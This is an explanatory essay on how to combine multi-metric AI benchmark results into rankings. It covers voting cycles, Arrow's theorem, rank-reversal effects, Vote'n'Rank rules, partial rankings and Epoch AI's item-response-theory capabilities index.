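A majority vote across accuracy, time and length can't rank GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, because the results form a cycle. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The vote also ignores the size of each win. It puts GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4, though few buyers would give up 25 points of accuracy to save 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes.

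The HELM data contain such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles can appear in most subjects and still be rare, because the 22 models with complete results form 1,540 groups of three. Even three unrelated metrics would produce a cycle in only one group out of 18 on average.

Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are in the comparison. For example, if two metrics rank four models A > B > C > D and a third ranks them B > C > D > A, B has a better average rank (1.67) than A (2). If C and D are removed, A has a better average rank (1.33) than B (1.67), although no metric has changed its ordering of A and B.

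| Models compared | Mean rank of A | Mean rank of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 | (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.67 | B |
| A and B only | (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 | (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.67 | A |

Each of the three metrics puts A and B in the same order in both comparisons. B wins the larger comparison only because C and D push A further down on the third metric. B's developer could therefore make B win by entering two weak models.

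This also happens with real data. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models by mean rank on accuracy, time and length. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on time relative to GPT-3.5. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. HELM's own rule ranks models by the average share of opponents they beat, which always gives the same order as the mean rank and so allows the same reversals. LATEC's mean ranks for explanation methods can also shift in this way.

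### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule of this kind avoids all such problems. Replace the voters with metrics and the candidates with models. Let Rᵢ be the ranking by metric i, and let F be a rule that turns the rankings R₁ to Rₙ into one overall ranking. With at least two metrics and three models, no F can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
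|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | F(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for all R₁, …, Rₙ |
| Social ordering | The result compares every pair and contains no cycles | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Weak Pareto | If every metric puts A above B, so does the result | If A ≻ᵢ B for all i, then A ≻ B |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B | If each Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ order A and B alike, so do F(R) and F(R′) |
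| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always decides | There is no i for which A ≻ᵢ B always implies A ≻ B |

Majority voting violates the second condition because it can produce cycles, and mean rank violates the fourth. Ranking by accuracy alone meets the first four conditions but violates non-dictatorship, because a single metric determines the ranking.

Universal domain requires the rule to handle every conceivable combination of rankings, including ones that never occur in practice, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular benchmark has a contradictory ranking. The theorem also applies only to rules that use only the order of the models. Averaging scores is outside its scope, because a model's average score stays the same whichever other models are included.

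Averaging has a different weakness, since it requires scores on comparable scales. If models score between 70 and 72 on one task and between 20 and 80 on another, the second will decide almost the whole ranking. Dividing each task's scores by their standard deviation would fix the imbalance, but the standard deviation depends on which models take part, so adding a third model could again change the order of two others.

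### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how easily such changes can reorder real rankings. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks.

Their measure of *diversity* is 1 − W, where W is Kendall's W for the rankings from the different tasks. Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. *Sensitivity* is the largest change in the final ranking that someone could cause without changing the order of the models on any task.

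For benchmarks that average scores, they imagine replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. If a share α of the key stays intact, each model's expected score becomes

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × p

where p is the score that any model would get on the random part. All scores on the task move closer together and keep their order, so the task has less influence on the average. A program then searches for the values of α, one per task, that disturb the final ranking most.

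| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

OpenLLM, a public leaderboard for open models, combines six quite different tasks. Among the 100 models in the analysis, one could move 85 places in the ranking. Zhang and Hardt conclude that more diverse benchmarks are more sensitive. They also conclude that no existing benchmark achieves a better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than a straight line between two artificial extremes, one with a single task repeated 100 times and one with random scores.

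Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. Changing the weights can't alter the result if all tasks rank the models identically, but it often can if they don't. The changes behind the table are also extreme, since the search may leave as little as 1% of a task's answer key intact, which nearly removes the task. But even with at least half of every answer key intact, the search could still reverse 13% of pairs on OpenLLM and move one model about 45 places. Anyone who uses the average of a diverse suite should therefore have a reason for the weights, even equal ones.

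For the benchmarks that combine ranks, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of models alone and then added whichever weaker models changed their order most. On more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. But seven of the eleven benchmarks come from one project with 26 models. Its top fifth has about five models, so moving half the length of the list means moving only two places.

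### Eight rules for different users

Since no rule satisfies every demand, a user can choose one that fits the purpose. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, offer eight rules from voting theory. The last column applies them to the example in which two metrics rank A > B > C > D and one ranks B > C > D > A:

| Rule | Who wins | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The model with the most first places | A |
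| Borda | The model with the most points, when last place earns 0 and each place above it earns one more | B |
| Dowdall | The same, with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 points | A |
| Threshold | The model with the fewest last places, then the fewest second-to-last places | B |
| Baldwin | The last model left after repeatedly removing the one with the fewest Borda points | A |
| Condorcet | The model that beats every other by majority, if there is one | A |
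| Copeland | The model with the most majority wins minus losses | A |
| Minimax | The model whose worst majority defeat is smallest | A |

Borda is equivalent to mean rank. A company that wants a model without serious weaknesses might choose the threshold rule, while one that wants a specialist that leads on as many tasks as possible might choose plurality. Users can also group tasks so that a type of task doesn't gain influence by having more tests. If a suite has three tests of question answering and two of text classification, each question-answering test can get a third of a vote and each classification test half a vote.

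Rofin and colleagues recalculated two language leaderboards with five of the rules. On GLUE, all five gave the same winner as the average score and matched it on at least six of the top seven systems. On SuperGLUE, Copeland, plurality and Dowdall gave a different winner. Human test-takers rose by up to 13 places on GLUE and came second under plurality and Dowdall, because they were best at several tasks.

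The paper also reports low correlations between the full rankings, such as a Kendall's tau of 0.41 on GLUE between Borda and the average score. This figure is doubtful because the two rankings have the same top seven and the same bottom seven out of 30 systems. For the correlation to be 0.41, they would have to order about four fifths of the pairs within the top, middle and bottom groups differently.

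To test independence of irrelevant alternatives, they started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already ranked. On GLUE this happened about 9 times with Dowdall, 8 with Borda and 3 with Copeland and minimax, but never with the average score. Because the systems were added at random, these counts describe ordinary use better than the worst cases that Zhang and Hardt searched for. Minimax was stable partly because it left 21 of the 30 systems tied.

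Developers can also find a flattering result by choosing among rules. In the example, B's developer could truthfully report a win under two recognized rules. The choice of rule, like the choice of metric and tasks, is informative only if developers make it before seeing the results.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) ranks one method above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflict, the pair stays unranked.

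Rodemann and Blocher compared three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training, on eight training problems. The criteria were how low an error the optimizer reached in a fixed time and how long it took to reach a given error. This gave eight partial rankings. They calculated how typical each ranking was of the whole set, rather than merging them, on a scale where higher values mean more typical. The most typical ranking scored 0.65. The least typical, at 0.29, came from training an older kind of network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimizer beat two refinements of itself. The designer of a benchmark for modern networks might drop that problem, while someone interested in older networks would have a reason to keep it.

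The weakness of partial rankings is that they may say very little when there are many criteria. With k unrelated criteria, the chance that one of two methods is better on all of them is

2 × (1/2)^k

which is 50% for two criteria, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Real criteria are usually correlated, so more pairs would be comparable, but a buyer may still end up with a long list of models that nothing clearly beats.

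### When majority voting works

Gordienko and colleagues instead drop universal domain and test whether the rankings in real benchmarks show any of three patterns, each of which is enough to prevent cycles.

A set of rankings is *single-peaked* if the models can stand in a line so that each metric has one best model and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. For the MMLU subject of human aging, the line is GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5:

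| Metric | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 > GPT-4-0613 > GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 > GPT-4-0613 > GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 > GPT-3.5 > GPT-4-1106 |

Each metric has a different winner, but the model in the middle of the line never comes last. Majority voting can produce a cycle among three models only if each comes last on some metric, so there is no cycle here. It ranks GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 third. A consistent ranking is guaranteed only with an odd number of metrics, because an even number can produce ties.

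The rankings are *group-separable* if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks all of one group above all of the other. They are *distance-restricted* (to degree 1) if any two metrics disagree on the order of at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with each of the 42 ways to choose at least three of six metrics, making 3,486 combinations. In 46.5% of these combinations, at least one of the three patterns held in every MMLU subject. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

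These figures are encouraging, but they depend heavily on the metrics. Four of the six are versions of accuracy that differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they tolerate in a correct answer. The other two measure time and output length. With three metrics, the results were as follows:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
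| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The ranking in the second row is consistent because two nearly identical accuracy metrics can outvote the efficiency metric almost every time. The last row is a better test of whether metrics for conflicting goals can produce a consistent ranking. Three unrelated metrics would rank three models consistently in 94% of cases and four models in 83%. Most of the model sets contained three to five models, so 80.84% may be no better than chance.

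The patterns were also rare on OpenML, a collection of datasets for comparing machine learning methods, holding in only 4 of 80 datasets. But majority voting can work without them. It gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets, and on 21 others, one method still beat all the rest. When no method beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every method outside it. This narrowed the choice on 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. A buyer can then choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most, such as accuracy.

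A consistent ranking can still be uncertain. When Gordienko and colleagues redrew the MMLU questions at random, the original winner beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

### One scale for tests that models didn't share

All the rules so far require every model to have a result on every metric. Over several years this becomes impossible, because new models score close to 100% on old tests and old models score close to 0% on new ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is meant to put all these models and tests on one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

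The method adapts *item response theory*, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small increase in capability takes models from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

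Suppose model P took only an easy test, model R took only a hard one, and model Q took both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | – |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | – | 50% |

The scale needs a fixed point, so let the easy test have difficulty 0, and let both slopes be 1. Solving the formula for capability gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score))

1. P's capability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.
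2. Q's capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.
3. Q scored 27% on the hard test, which puts Q about 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3.
4. R scored 50% on the hard test, so R's capability is also 3.

R's estimated capability is therefore two units above P's, although they never took the same test, and R should score about 95% on the easy one. This comparison depends entirely on Q's scores. If Q had also scored 88% on the hard test, that test would have difficulty 0, and R would rank below P. As with mean ranks, a third model's results can reverse the order of two others. This is reasonable here because Q's scores are evidence of how hard the tests are. But if Q's developer had trained it specifically for the hard test, the method would underestimate that test's difficulty and therefore R's capability.

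Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer results, so each remaining model links at least four benchmarks and a single odd score distorts the results less. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index instead uses Bayesian statistics, which also estimate each value's uncertainty. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the published scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130, GPT-5 set to 150 and no maximum.

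### How well one number fits

In the paper, the formula accounts for 86% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.86), with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Part of that 86% comes from the difficulty parameter, which captures the difference between easy and hard benchmarks but gives no information about the models. Within individual benchmarks, the fit is still good for a single number per model, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

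The fit is much too loose to separate the leading models. In late 2025 the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gap of 0.2 changes the expected score by at most 5 points, which is half the typical error. Combining many benchmarks averages out some of that error, but models with similar index values could easily be in the wrong order.

Some errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where a model guesses where a picture comes from, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, in which two dimensions explain most of the variation. The first is roughly general capability. Burnham calls the second "Claudiness",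 a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

Shi and colleagues looked for a common dimension in their collection of agent benchmarks, which has results for 16 combinations of model and harness. The strongest single dimension explains 67.1% of the variation between benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation between individual tasks. Averaging over a benchmark's tasks cancels out much of the luck in each attempt and many of the differences between tasks, so part of the apparent unity of AI capability comes from averaging. A general index is therefore likely to predict performance on a particular task less well than its fit to benchmark scores suggests.

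### Trends over time

A single benchmark can track progress only while scores are well away from 0% and 100%, but the combined scale covers a longer period. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, a gap of roughly two years of progress at that rate.

The choice of benchmarks affects the trend much less than it affects which model wins on a small suite. Ho and colleagues re-estimated the trend 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether developers inflate the scores they advertise. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that a leading developer had reported publicly than on others. This difference is equivalent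 to less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant.

Capability on this scale also predicts METR's 50% time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison. The fit is evidence that the index measures more than performance on its own benchmarks, because METR's tasks are about software, while the benchmarks in the paper probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning.

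Claims about changes in the trend need more caution. The method estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when Ho and colleagues applied it to simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons also seem to have grown faster from 2024, and the two results together are better evidence of an acceleration than the index alone.

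### What the index leaves out

The choice of benchmarks still affects the scores of individual models. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice even though the answers stayed the same, just as the four versions of accuracy dominate many of the votes on MMLU. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the formula to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks have only an overall score available.

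The data also combine results from different harnesses. When a model had several scores on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest. A model that more people have tested in more settings therefore has more chances to get a high score, which may favor well-known models.

The index leaves out price and speed, and none of the benchmarks in the paper tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists prompt injection. Adding safety tests to the same formula would hardly help, because good results in mathematics could then make up for a tendency to obey instructions hidden in emails. How much one should offset the other depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, as it did for the two filters.

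Epoch AI warns that the index can also give a low score to a highly specialized model that is very capable in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate indices for areas such as software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. The software engineering and mathematics indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculate each model's capability from the benchmarks in that field. A company that needs a coding assistant can start with the software engineering index, then compare prices and safety results among the top few models.
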